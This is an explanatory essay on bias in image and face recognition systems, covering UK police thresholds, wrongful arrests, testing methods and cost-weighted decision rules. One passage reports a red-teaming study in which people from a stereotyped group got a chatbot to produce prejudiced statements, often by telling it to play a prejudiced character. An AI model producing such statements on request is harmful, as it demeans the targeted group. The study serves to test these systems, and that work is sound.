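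The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists what threshold they now use. But the Home Office says that at the police's threshold, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software did this only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. If the Home Office took its figure from that test, the police are using a threshold at which the bias is large.

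### The replacement that hasn't arrived

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory has also tested. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results gives no error rates, but states that at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between demographic groups.

In December 2025, the Home Office expected to begin testing the new algorithm in early 2026. By November 2026, it was still not in general use. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces could start adopting it "from next year" and described it as "without bias", a stronger claim than the earlier one, which applied only to certain settings.

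The difference matters because the old software also has a setting at which it made no false positives about anyone in the test, and the police didn't want to use a stricter threshold. Idemia's algorithm may well miss fewer matches while providing the same protection. But the Home Office says the police can consider changing its settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again find that they get too few leads at the fair setting, they could ask for a lower one again.

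A better algorithm was probably available all along. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec said that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias, but the laboratory tested only the old version. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that an algorithm used by the Metropolitan and South Wales forces showed no demographic variation in retrospective search. The significance of that result depends on which errors the testers counted, because Cognitec's software also looked fair until the laboratory applied a threshold.

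### What the inspectors found in November 2026

The Home Office's main defence was that trained people check every match. It asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police, to examine how this worked in practice. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the resulting report. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and required further enquiries before they acted on it. Others knew but didn't always look for enough supporting evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

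This is the same kind of context failure as the one at Kenwood High School, because officers treated an output they were meant to check as a finding. Most investigators may well follow the rules, and the inspectors say the worst cases are few. But police chiefs had used the human checks to justify a lower threshold, so even occasional failures to check weaken the argument for it.

The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had uploaded probe images that were blurred or showed several faces, and forces had kept custody photos that they should have deleted. Searches can therefore still return people whose photos should no longer be in the database.

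According to CaraComp, 74% of searches returned at least one possible match in the year to March 2026. The share was 56% before the police raised the threshold in 2024 and 14% while the higher threshold was in force. The figures may not be strictly comparable, but 74% makes it very unlikely that the police have gone back to the higher threshold.

Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said the police were committed to using the technology ethically and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch thought the findings were alarming and said people could be arrested for crimes in towns they had never visited.

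The inspectors complained that no comprehensive law governs the technology, though the government had announced a week earlier that it would introduce one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor and enforce standards. The body could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. The government said in the accompanying announcement that police technology will need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. These proposals are not yet law, and a testing requirement wouldn't have prevented what happened in 2024, because the police already had the test results.

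### From Gender Shades to the NIST tests

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had documented similar gaps years before in commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo of their face. The programs made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. The paper's method, which has been at least as influential as its result, was to report error rates for combinations of gender and skin type, because a problem confined to darker-skinned women partly disappears in an average for all women or all darker-skinned people. The same thing happens in the British test, where the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 is 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people but 9.9% for Black women.

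Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, so *Gender Shades* couldn't show how well police searches work. NIST, the US standards institute, tested recognition in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*, NIST found significant gaps for women and people with darker skin in some algorithms, but also significantly better results than earlier research had. It advised caution in drawing conclusions from the earlier studies.

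The companies that sell the technology emphasise the improvement. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* notes that the most accurate algorithms showed "undetectable" differences between groups, and argues that this casts doubt on the idea that face recognition is inherently biased. This is a fair argument, since a flaw that some products avoid can't be inherent in the technology. But people whose faces come up in a police search are affected by the product the police bought, and British police were still using one with a large gap between groups.

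Even the best algorithms still have gaps. CaraComp cites an analysis, published by the Federation of American Scientists, of the top-performing algorithm as of March 2025. Its false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio alone doesn't show that the algorithm is worse than Cognitec's, because it doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in ten million, the women's would be only about one in 28,000. The comparison also appears to use two groups at opposite extremes, and most pairs of groups would be much closer. Because the top algorithms have become more accurate for everyone, even an enormous ratio can reflect a small absolute difference. But in a database of 19 million faces, even a very small rate gives some people a real chance of wrongly turning up in a search.

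### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Police in the United States have arrested the wrong people after trusting false matches. In 2023 Richard Dillon was accused of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He said he had been over 300 miles away, but police arrested him. The key evidence against his alibi was a software match between his photo and an image of the suspect, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit against the police department. CBS counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years.

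That is a small number for a country as large as the United States, but it includes only known cases. It also can't show how often the software is wrong, because nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests.

Dillon's case shows a weakness in the checks that British police rely on. A search of millions of photos picks out whoever looks most like the suspect, so when the software is wrong, it often returns an innocent person who closely resembles the suspect. An operator who compares the two faces repeats the software's test on a pair chosen to be hard to tell apart, and so does a second officer or a witness who picks the same man out of a set of photos. Evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face, such as where his phone was, is much more useful. The police should have tested the match against Dillon's alibi, which was evidence of this kind, but they dismissed the alibi because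 of the match.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky refused in November 2026 to dismiss a lawsuit over a similar arrest. Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, accusing him of relying on the match alone. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

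The judge also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued personally unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he did what Osorio alleges. But the ruling means an officer who makes an arrest on a match alone may be held personally liable, whatever the software's error rate.

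According to Osorio's complaint, Kilmer's department already had a policy against identifying a suspect from a match alone. British police have much the same rule, but their inspectors found investigators who didn't know about it. Meredith thought there was "good reason" to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have got an arrest warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Neither a judge nor a suspect can question a match that the police don't mention. In Britain this may be hard to correct afterwards because, according to CaraComp, the inspectors found that police don't always record their searches.

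## Why designers did not foresee these failures

British police chiefs knew more than a year before the public did that their face-search software made unequal errors. Google, by contrast, seems to have been surprised when its photo app labelled two Black friends "gorillas". No single explanation is likely to cover both cases, and each of the usual explanations fits some of the six cases much better than others.

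### Tests with the same gaps as the training data

Developers often make a training set and a test set by splitting one collection at random, so anything rare in the training set is about as rare in the test set. If 200 of 100,000 photos show people with dark skin, a random test set of 10,000 will contain about 20 of them, too few to affect the overall score much.

Perspective, the comment filter, fits this explanation best. The biased model and the repaired one performed almost equally well on its ordinary test comments, so those comments evidently had the same shortage of harmless sentences containing "gay" as the training comments. The tests on African American English had a related fault, since the training and test tweets contained the same raters' mistakes.

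A better test set can reveal an error before release. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work on machine-learning products at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 others. One interviewee's team discussed how its image captioner might fail and tried to build a test set that would catch those failures. The team found that the software often called female doctors nurses, and traced the error to imbalances in the training data.

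The error in the cooking photos can't be explained by groups missing from the test data. The test set had plenty of male cooks and recorded their gender, so anyone could have seen that the model halved the share of cooks labeled male. Developers had missed this kind of error because accuracy scores don't show it. In the police case, the National Physical Laboratory's test likewise included Black women, but the software's success at finding the right person didn't reveal that its false positives were uneven across groups.

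It is still common to judge a model's fairness by its overall performance. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience in 23 countries. At least seven used ordinary measures such as accuracy to judge whether a model was fair. One said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

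### Half a million pairings

A harmless label and a harmless photo can be insulting together, so a developer has to check the pairings. For a photo labeller with 10,000 labels and 50 social groups, there are 500,000 pairings. Checking each one for ten seconds would take one person about eight months of full-time work.

Even that would cover only one group at a time. There are 1,225 ways to combine two of the 50 groups, such as Black people and women, which adds more than 12 million pairings. A label can also demean a group when the photo shows no people, as when "costume" is applied to a religious group's wedding clothes. For these reasons, Katzman and colleagues think a complete list is probably impossible.

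But a list doesn't have to be complete to include the worst cases. Anyone who knew the history and spent an hour thinking about what a photo app should never call a Black person would have written down "gorilla", one of the best-known racist insults. The number of pairings is a better excuse for missing "costume" than for missing "gorilla".

The explanation fits CLIP best, because its users write their own labels, so designers can't review them in advance. It hardly applies to some of the other cases. In the study of gendered object labels, the researchers scored all 132 pairings of 66 objects with two genders, and a gun detector has only one label to check.

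### Five ways to look for bad labels

Katzman and colleagues sort the existing tests of image taggers into five approaches. The six cases include a test that resembles each one.

| Approach | What the tester does | Similar test in the six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence-based | Looks for labels, images or pairings already known to be bad | OpenAI counted how often CLIP labelled faces "gorilla" or "thief" |
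| Distribution-based | Compares how often different groups get a label, or compares the output with the training data | Zhao and colleagues compared men's share of cooks before and after training |
| Performance-based | Compares accuracy between groups | The National Physical Laboratory compared false positive rates by race and gender |
| Perturbation-based | Changes one part of an input and checks whether the label changes | AlgorithmWatch put a light overlay on a dark-skinned hand |
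| Internals-based | Examines what the model represents or relies on internally | Marin-Llobet and colleagues found internal signs of "female" in models that answered "male" |

Only the incidence-based approach requires someone to name the bad pairing first. With a distribution-based test, a developer could run the labeller on thousands of photos of each group, rank the labels by how much their frequency differs between groups, and read the top 200. If the labeller often called Black people gorillas, the word would appear near the top even if nobody had thought to check for it. The developer would still need to know which group each photo shows, and the list would include many harmless differences. An error that affects one photo in a million probably wouldn't appear in the list.

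The other approaches also have limits. Changing one part of a photo can isolate a cause, but only for the photos and changes the tester thought to try. Examining a model's internals usually requires access that outsiders don't have. Katzman and colleagues conclude that no approach is definitive and that developers should use several. They also show that each approach can measure any of their four types of representational harm, so a developer who reports a "bias score" needs to say which harm it is meant to measure.

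Developers have trouble using the tests that researchers publish. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate language-model systems for such harms. At most two of them used any given public dataset or tool. One had looked at a Jigsaw dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech filters and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Half were uneasy about public benchmarks because a model might have seen the answers in training. Even when a test is valid, developers may not know what to do about the score, and one interviewee asked, "when will this number become problematic?"

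### Builders and testers who lack the experience

Deborah Raji told Kayser-Bril in 2020 that the teams building these products were overwhelmingly white and male, so during development they were unlikely to find errors that affected other people. Similarly, two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company hadn't asked enough employees to try Google Photos.

One of Goff and colleagues' experiments also gives this explanation some support, since few of the white students who took part said they knew of the stereotype that makes "gorilla" an insult.

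Holstein and colleagues found that developers worry about their own blind spots. Some teams meet to imagine everything offensive their product could do, but one interviewee pointed out that nobody on a team has expertise in every type of bias. That interviewee's image captioner kept misidentifying celebrities from some countries. The obvious remedy was to add photos of them, but while the team knew what Beyoncé looked like, nobody on it knew what the Taiwanese celebrities looked like.

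Sometimes the person who could foresee a failure works elsewhere. An interviewee in the same study, who built general machine-learning tools, said that software for evaluating writing should perhaps be checked separately on native and non-native speakers. Five years later, several AI-text detectors on the market flagged most of the essays in a test of second-language English. Of the survey respondents asked, 67% said that tools for sharing this kind of knowledge between teams would be very or extremely useful.

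A more diverse team would still miss many rare errors. Suppose Google Photos made the "gorilla" error for one in every 1,000 Black users. If 100 Black employees had tried the app, the chance that it made the error for at least one of them would have been about 10%. With 1,000 testers, the chance would have been 63%. The former employees may well be right that more testers would have helped, but Google might have needed very many.

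The explanation is weaker for the police and school cases. A person whose custody photo wrongly appears in a search never sees the result, so belonging to the affected group doesn't help anyone notice the error. At Kenwood High School, the designers would have benefited from knowing what it is like to be a worried principal trying to read an alert on a phone.

### People and procedures left out of the test

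In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) blame abstraction, a habit that computer scientists learn in their first course. Abstraction means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. It makes software easier to design and reuse, but whether a person is treated fairly depends on what people do with the output.

Their main example is a tool that scores criminal defendants to help judges decide whether to detain them before trial. Suppose the tool rates 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants as high risk, and its makers therefore advertise it as fair. If judges detain 90% of the high-risk Black defendants but only 60% of the high-risk white ones, they will detain 27% of all Black defendants and 18% of all white defendants on the tool's advice, so the makers' claim would hold only for the scores.

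Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap, and describe four others:

- *Portability trap*: reusing a tool in a setting where its assumptions no longer hold.
- *Formalism trap*: treating a mathematical definition of fairness as if it captured the whole idea.
- *Ripple effect trap*: overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- *Solutionism trap*: never asking whether the problem needs a technical solution at all.

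Jigsaw built Perspective to detect rudeness, so a website that uses it to look for hateful accounts falls into the portability trap. The British investigators who stopped looking for other evidence once facial recognition software had given them a name are an example of the ripple effect trap. A laboratory test can't detect either problem, however good the test data are.

Kenwood is the clearest case of harm outside the software, but it is a weaker example of the framing trap than it seems. The school district had planned for people to review the alerts, but not for a principal who missed that an alert had been cancelled. Selbst and colleagues admit that nobody can design for every social circumstance, and advise developers to include at least one technical and one social element in what they analyse. The district's plan would have met that standard. It would have been more useful to list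 everyone who received an alert and ask what each could do with it.

This explanation does not fit the "gorilla" label, which the app showed directly to the user, with no judge or principal in between. The same is true of the gendered labels. These errors were in the output itself, and a narrow technical test could have caught them.

### Problems that people already knew about

None of the explanations that depend on ignorance fit the police case, because police leaders went back to the lower threshold even though they knew about the bias. OpenAI also knew about CLIP's insulting labels, since it published them in the paper that introduced the model.

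Google may also have had a partial warning, because its software had earlier labelled people as dogs. If Google knew this before it released the app, it only had to ask which animal labels would be worse, and for whom, which is much easier than reviewing half a million pairings. But nothing suggests that anyone at Google knew about the "gorilla" label before Jacky Alciné found it.

Many developers suspect problems they haven't looked for. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, about half of those asked said their team had found possible fairness problems in its products. Of the rest, 55% thought undetected problems probably or definitely existed. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none. The survey is from 2018 and relied on people passing it to colleagues, so the percentages may not hold for the industry today.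 But Boufaied and colleagues found in 2025 that fairness still often got lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

Harvey and colleagues describe a subtler form of tolerance, in which several interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms they couldn't think how to fix. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the team never finds out how common the harm is and can later say truthfully that it didn't know. So it isn't always clear whether a failure was unforeseen or tolerated. Harvey and colleagues sent cold emails to 73 other practitioners and interviewed only one, and they caution that their 12 interviewees may have had more trouble than most.

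### Do separate error rates and public complaints help?

Good evidence supports disaggregated evaluation as a way to find errors, such as the false positives for Black women in the British test. Its main limit, as the police case shows, is that knowing about a gap doesn't oblige anyone to close it.

Many developers also can't calculate separate error rates for each group, because they don't know which group each user belongs to. Holstein and colleagues report that American school districts and privacy law typically stop companies from collecting this information about pupils. A team working on automated hiring tried a program that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but rejected it as unreliable. Such a program would itself need an audit before anyone could trust error rates based on its guesses.

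In a user-led audit, the people who use a product find its faults. Alciné did this by accident, and AlgorithmWatch did it on purpose when it tested Google's image service with thermometers. Such audits can be very effective. In the thermometer case, the "gun" label disappeared within three days. Companies also depend on them. A software engineer told Holstein and colleagues that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online", and 51% of survey respondents said their teams often discovered serious problems only after release.

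Raji objects that by the time somebody complains, the software has already harmed many others. User-led audits also work only if users can see the output. Anyone can type a sentence into a public comment filter and see the result, but pupils can't see the alerts that a gun detector sends about them.

One bad example, such as the thermometer, also doesn't show how common the error is. A manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that coworkers would accept a problem much more easily if shown a hundred examples of it. A complaint may therefore be most useful as the start of a larger test, which the company is usually best placed to run.

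### Do incident databases help?

An incident database collects reports of past failures so that other developers can learn from them. The AI Incident Database, for example, has an entry for the "gorilla" label. Such reports should help with the pairing problem, since a new team can start from failures that others have reported.

Companies have a mixed record of catching repeats of known errors. Google caught a similar error in its Nest camera before release, perhaps because its testers now knew what to look for. Facebook evidently didn't catch its "Primates" prompt in time, though it almost certainly knew about Google's mistake. A lack of information is therefore unlikely to be the problem with very famous errors. A database is probably more useful for obscure ones, such as tagging wedding clothes "costume".

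Obscure errors are also less likely to get into a database. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) proposes using Reddit comments to track new harms. It acknowledges that Reddit's users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated, so its list probably under-represents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. A team that relied on such a list could keep many of the blind spots it was trying to fix.

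### Testing by the people a stereotype targets

A company can instead ask members of a stereotyped group to test its system before release by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, which is called red-teaming. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* and measured how it affected the testers. The 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to people from the capital's prestigious universities.

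Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce prejudiced statements about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many drew on their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he built a scenario around such a parent, which an outsider might not have thought to do.

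The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that they would have done worse. The participants also judged their own success. In nearly half of the attempts, they told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and following such an instruction is a different fault from that of a photo app that produces insulting output unprompted. When participants instead asked for a supposedly objective account of society, they succeeded in 7 of 16 attempts. However, Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than non-members did.

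The testers' distress rose sharply during the session, with an effect size of 1.08, which is large by convention. They also became more conscious of stigma and felt that other people valued their group less, but their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 testers had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a sense that their future might not turn out well. This happened even though the researchers had excluded applicants who showed signs of trauma, monitored everyone for distress and provided a guided meditation afterwards. A company that skipped those precautions could do more harm.

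The study had no comparison group doing equally hard work on a neutral subject, so some of the distress may have come from the effort and frustration of the task. The fall in participants' overall regard for their group was only just statistically significant. But tiredness doesn't easily explain why they became more conscious of stigma against their group.

Most participants nevertheless wanted to continue. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short, and many felt they were protecting others like themselves. The pay was $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour, which seems low for work that uses painful experiences to improve a company's product.

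Automated safety tools cannot yet fully replace people with personal experience of disability. *ABLEIST* (2025) examined 2,820 hiring conversations written by six language models and reports that existing tools detected none of the harms it found, many of which were subtle slights against disabled candidates. Experts with such experience had helped refine the definitions of those harms. The comparison somewhat favors the paper's measures, because the researchers designed them to catch the subtle harms that older tools ignore.

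### Can language models list the pairings in advance?

A developer could have a language model rate all 500,000 pairings for offensiveness, in far less than the eight months a person would need, and then have people review the worst 5,000. This makes Katzman and colleagues' objection less serious than it was in 2023, at least for pairings of one group with one label. It is still unclear whether the model would put the right pairings in the top 5,000.

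In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a high income, and the researchers recorded what else the model made up about the character. They found 1,580 associations that were unusually common, including one between high income and being Jewish, which appeared in 10 of the 23 models. They asked 247 people in Britain and the models to rate how harmful each association was.

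The models' ratings agreed fairly well with people's (correlation 0.62). The models rated harm lower than people did for associations involving religion, immigration, age, income and education, and slightly higher for gender. The average gaps were small, at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But they were similar across models from different companies, so asking a second model wouldn't help much. Pairings about religion or class would be more likely than others to fall just below the developer's cut-off.

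The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since about 90% of the raters were white and all lived in Britain. About half of the harmful associations that models produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. British raters would probably see little harm in a remark that someone's university is outside the capital, but Kim and colleagues' participants would recognise the insult at once.

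Models also tend to give obvious answers when asked an open question. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) argue in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* that tools such as *Farsight* (2024), which uses a language model to help developers imagine harms, act like a single expert and produce plausible but generic lists. They instead have a language model play many different people affected by a product, who pass ideas to one another. For a companion chatbot, the resulting risks were about 1.1 points more novel on a five-point scale than those from asking one model, and no less plausible or severe. Teams of young chatbot users who started from the resulting list also thought of more risks than teams who started from a list by AI practitioners.

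This is encouraging, and the method might have helped at Kenwood if the simulated people had included a school principal. But the study tested a chatbot, not a classifier, and a longer list of novel and plausible risks may still omit the one that later causes harm.

Past incidents are a poor test of whether a model can predict these failures, because current models were trained on reports of them. A leading model asked today what a photo labeller might get wrong will probably mention the gorilla label that made the news in 2015. A fairer test would be to have a model list the worst pairings for a new product before its release, seal the list, and compare it with users' complaints a year later.

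## How to weigh the harms that a low error rate hides

A developer with a list of possible errors still has to decide which to prevent first, and how much accuracy to give up to prevent them. In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) traces the "gorilla" label to a bad decision of this kind. He thinks it "almost certain" that Google had designed its photo labeller to treat all errors as equally serious, in which case calling a person a gorilla would have counted the same as confusing a Norfolk terrier with a Norwich terrier, two very similar breeds of dog.

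Russell separates perception from decision. A program that reports a 70% chance of a Norfolk terrier and a 30% chance of a Norwich only has to be accurate. Posting a label under somebody's photo is an action with consequences, and the probabilities alone don't determine which action is best.

He is guessing about Google's code, and the fault may have been more in how the software chose a label than in how the model learned. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that developers rarely train a classifier to minimise the number of errors. They usually minimise log loss, which penalises the model for giving the right answer a low probability. Flores and colleagues show that this amounts to averaging over many different assumptions about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The software treats all errors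 as equally bad only at the last step, when it picks the most probable label. Developers can change that step without retraining the model.

### The decision rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard alternative. For a photo *x*, choose the label *y* that gives the smallest value of

Σₖ P(*k* | *x*) × C(*k*, *y*)

Here P(*k* | *x*) is the probability that the photo belongs to class *k*, and C(*k*, *y*) is the cost of labelling a photo of class *k* as *y*. The sum covers every class the photo might belong to. If all errors cost the same, the rule picks the most probable label. Otherwise, it can be best to choose a less probable one. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

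The costs can be in any unit, not just money, because only their relative size matters. Multiplying them all by ten doesn't change any decision. The table gives invented costs for a photo that shows either a gorilla or a person.

| | It shows a gorilla | It shows a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Label it "gorilla"** | 0 | 10,000 |
| **Give no label** | 1 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the photo shows a person, applying the label has an expected harm of 10,000 × *p* and withholding it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The label is justified only when applying it has the smaller expected harm, which requires *p* to be below about 1 in 10,000.

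A photo with a 2% chance of showing a person is therefore far from safe to label "gorilla". The expected harm is 200 with the label and 0.98 without it, yet software that picks the most probable label would choose "gorilla" with 98% confidence. For a clear zoo picture with a one-in-a-million chance of showing a person, the expected harm is 0.01 with the label and about 1 without it, so the rule allows the label.

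For a yes-or-no decision, the same rule gives a threshold equal to the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from the two errors. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) gives an example with a loss of 1 for a false positive and 2 for a false negative, so the threshold is one third.

The threshold for a gun detector depends on who receives the alert. If the harm of missing a gun is rated 1,000 and the harm of needlessly interrupting a trained reviewer is rated 1, the software should raise an alert whenever the chance of a gun is above about 0.1%. That threshold would still be right even if most of the alerts were false. But if the harm of sending armed police to an unarmed teenager is rated 100, nobody should call the police unless the chance of a gun is above about 9%.

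### Can anyone trust a stated 1 in 10,000?

The gorilla calculation works only if the model's probabilities are right. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that 30% of the photos it gives a 30% chance of showing a person do show one. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) cites earlier research in which the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy often exceeded ten percentage points, far more than the limit for "gorilla" of a hundredth of one percentage point.

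Image classifiers tend to be overconfident. *ADS-C* (2026) examined one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. For the median picture, the classifier gave the other nine labels a combined probability of less than one in a million. This confidence may be justified for some easy pictures, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test pictures, far too few to confirm it. Even to check a claimed 1 in 10,000 chance that a photo shows a person, a developer would need to find no people in about 30,000 photos with that score.

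The probability also depends on the mix of photos, and Elkan gives a formula for correcting it when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of gorillas and people, while users' albums contain 10,000 photos of people for every photo of a gorilla. The odds that a picture shows a person must then be multiplied by 10,000. A 1 in 100,000 chance that it shows a person, correct for the training photos, becomes about 9% in an album, and the expected harm of the label rises from 0.1 to about 900. The formula assumes that photos of each class look the same in training as in albums, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

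Underestimating the probability also does much more harm than overestimating it. If the model reports 1 in 100,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000, the developer allows a label with an expected harm of 10 to avoid a harm of about 1. If the model reports 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100,000, withholding the label does only about 0.9 more harm than allowing it. A little doubt is therefore enough to justify withholding a label. A developer who is 99% sure that the model's 1 in 100,000 is right, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the truth is 1 in 50, should put the expected harm of the label at about 2.1 and withhold it.

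Good overall calibration can still hide harm to a particular group. As *Geometric Calibration* notes, knowing that 70% of a model's 70%-confident answers are correct doesn't identify the 30% that will fail. If the failures are mostly photos of dark-skinned people, the model's estimated chance of error can be right on average but much too low for them.

Permanently blocking the label "gorilla" is the simplest response, but it leaves even clear zoo pictures of gorillas unlabeled. A developer could instead allow the label only where a separate program finds no person in the photo, though that program might miss the same faces the classifier mislabels. In his slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), Russell suggests that software should be uncertain about how harmful each error is, label only what is safe to label, answer "don't know" to the rest and ask people for guidance. In 2018, Google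 Photos gave a similar answer, "Hmm... not seeing this clearly yet," to a clear picture of a gorilla with two babies, but it did so because the label was blocked, not because it was uncertain about the photo.

### Four ways to choose between two labellers

Expected cost is only one way to weigh errors. The table compares two invented photo labellers on 900,000 photos of people from a majority group and 100,000 of people from a minority. Labeller A often withholds a label, which the test counts as an error. Labeller B labels more freely and makes one degrading error, about a person from the minority. The expected-cost calculation gives that error a weight of 10,000 and every other error a weight of 1.

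| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, majority | 45,000 (5%) | 18,000 (2%) |
| Errors, minority | 5,000 (5%) | 4,000 (4%) |
| Degrading errors among these | 0 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 5% | 2.2% |
| Total cost | 50,000 | about 32,000 |

Four plausible rules split evenly between them.

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | B | 32,000 against 50,000 |
| Lowest error rate for the worst-off group | B | 4% against 5% |
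| Most equal error rates | A | No gap, against two percentage points |
| No degrading errors | A | None, against one |

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes expected cost as a generalised error rate. Like the error rate, expected cost ignores who bears the errors. It also depends heavily on the figure of 10,000, which nobody measured. If that figure were above about 28,000, A would have the lower total.

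The rule for the worst-off group protects the minority but can ignore a lot of harm to everyone else. If B's error rate for the minority were 6%, the rule would choose A instead, although B would still make 27,000 fewer errors for the majority and 1,000 more for the minority. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) asks whether a fair system should give everybody the same chance of a benefit or minimise the harm to the least advantaged. These aims can conflict, because at B's original error rates, A treats the groups equally but has a higher error rate for both.

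A ban on degrading errors is hard to enforce by testing. Even if A makes none in a million photos, its true rate could be as high as about three in a million, so the test gives little reason to think that A is safer than B. A company can enforce the ban much better through design, for example by deleting the label. In the decision rule, a ban is equivalent to an infinite penalty, which rules out the label for every photo with any chance of showing a person.

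### Is a demeaning label wrong if nobody is worse off?

A ban needs some reason why an error should be beyond any trade-off. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman offers one in her account of what makes discrimination wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All people have equal moral worth.
2. Treating people differently demeans some of them if it expresses that they are worth less, and if whoever does it has the power or standing to put them down.
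3. What an act expresses depends on its social and historical setting. The actor's intentions don't settle it, and neither does whether anyone is hurt.
4. Demeaning people is wrong, because it denies their equal worth.
5. So a distinction that demeans people is wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off.

This account fits the "gorilla" label better than theories that locate the wrong in the discriminator's mind, since nobody at Google seems to have thought less of Jacky Alciné. The label gets its meaning from the history of the insult, and Google's reach gives it plenty of power.

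The third premise is the most doubtful. A machine made the error by accident, and it isn't obvious that an accident expresses anything. If a faulty keyboard typed a slur, the reader would be startled but would hardly think that the keyboard or its maker had ranked anyone as inferior. The best reply is that releasing the app was itself demeaning, because doing so without checking how it treats Black people suggests that the company didn't think they mattered enough to check. By that reasoning, Facebook's "Primates" prompt was worse than Google's label, because by 2021 the error was well known in the industry.

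The main rival view holds that only effects on people count:

1. An act wrongs people only if it makes somebody worse off.
2. A label that nobody sees, or that bothers nobody, makes nobody worse off.
3. So such a label wrongs nobody, whatever it would mean to a historian.

Someone who accepts this view can still condemn what happened to Alciné, because it hurt him and could hurt others who heard about it. The view also quantifies harm, which a cost matrix requires. Hellman's argument can establish that calling a person a gorilla is wrong, but not whether it is as bad as mislabelling a thousand kettles or a million.

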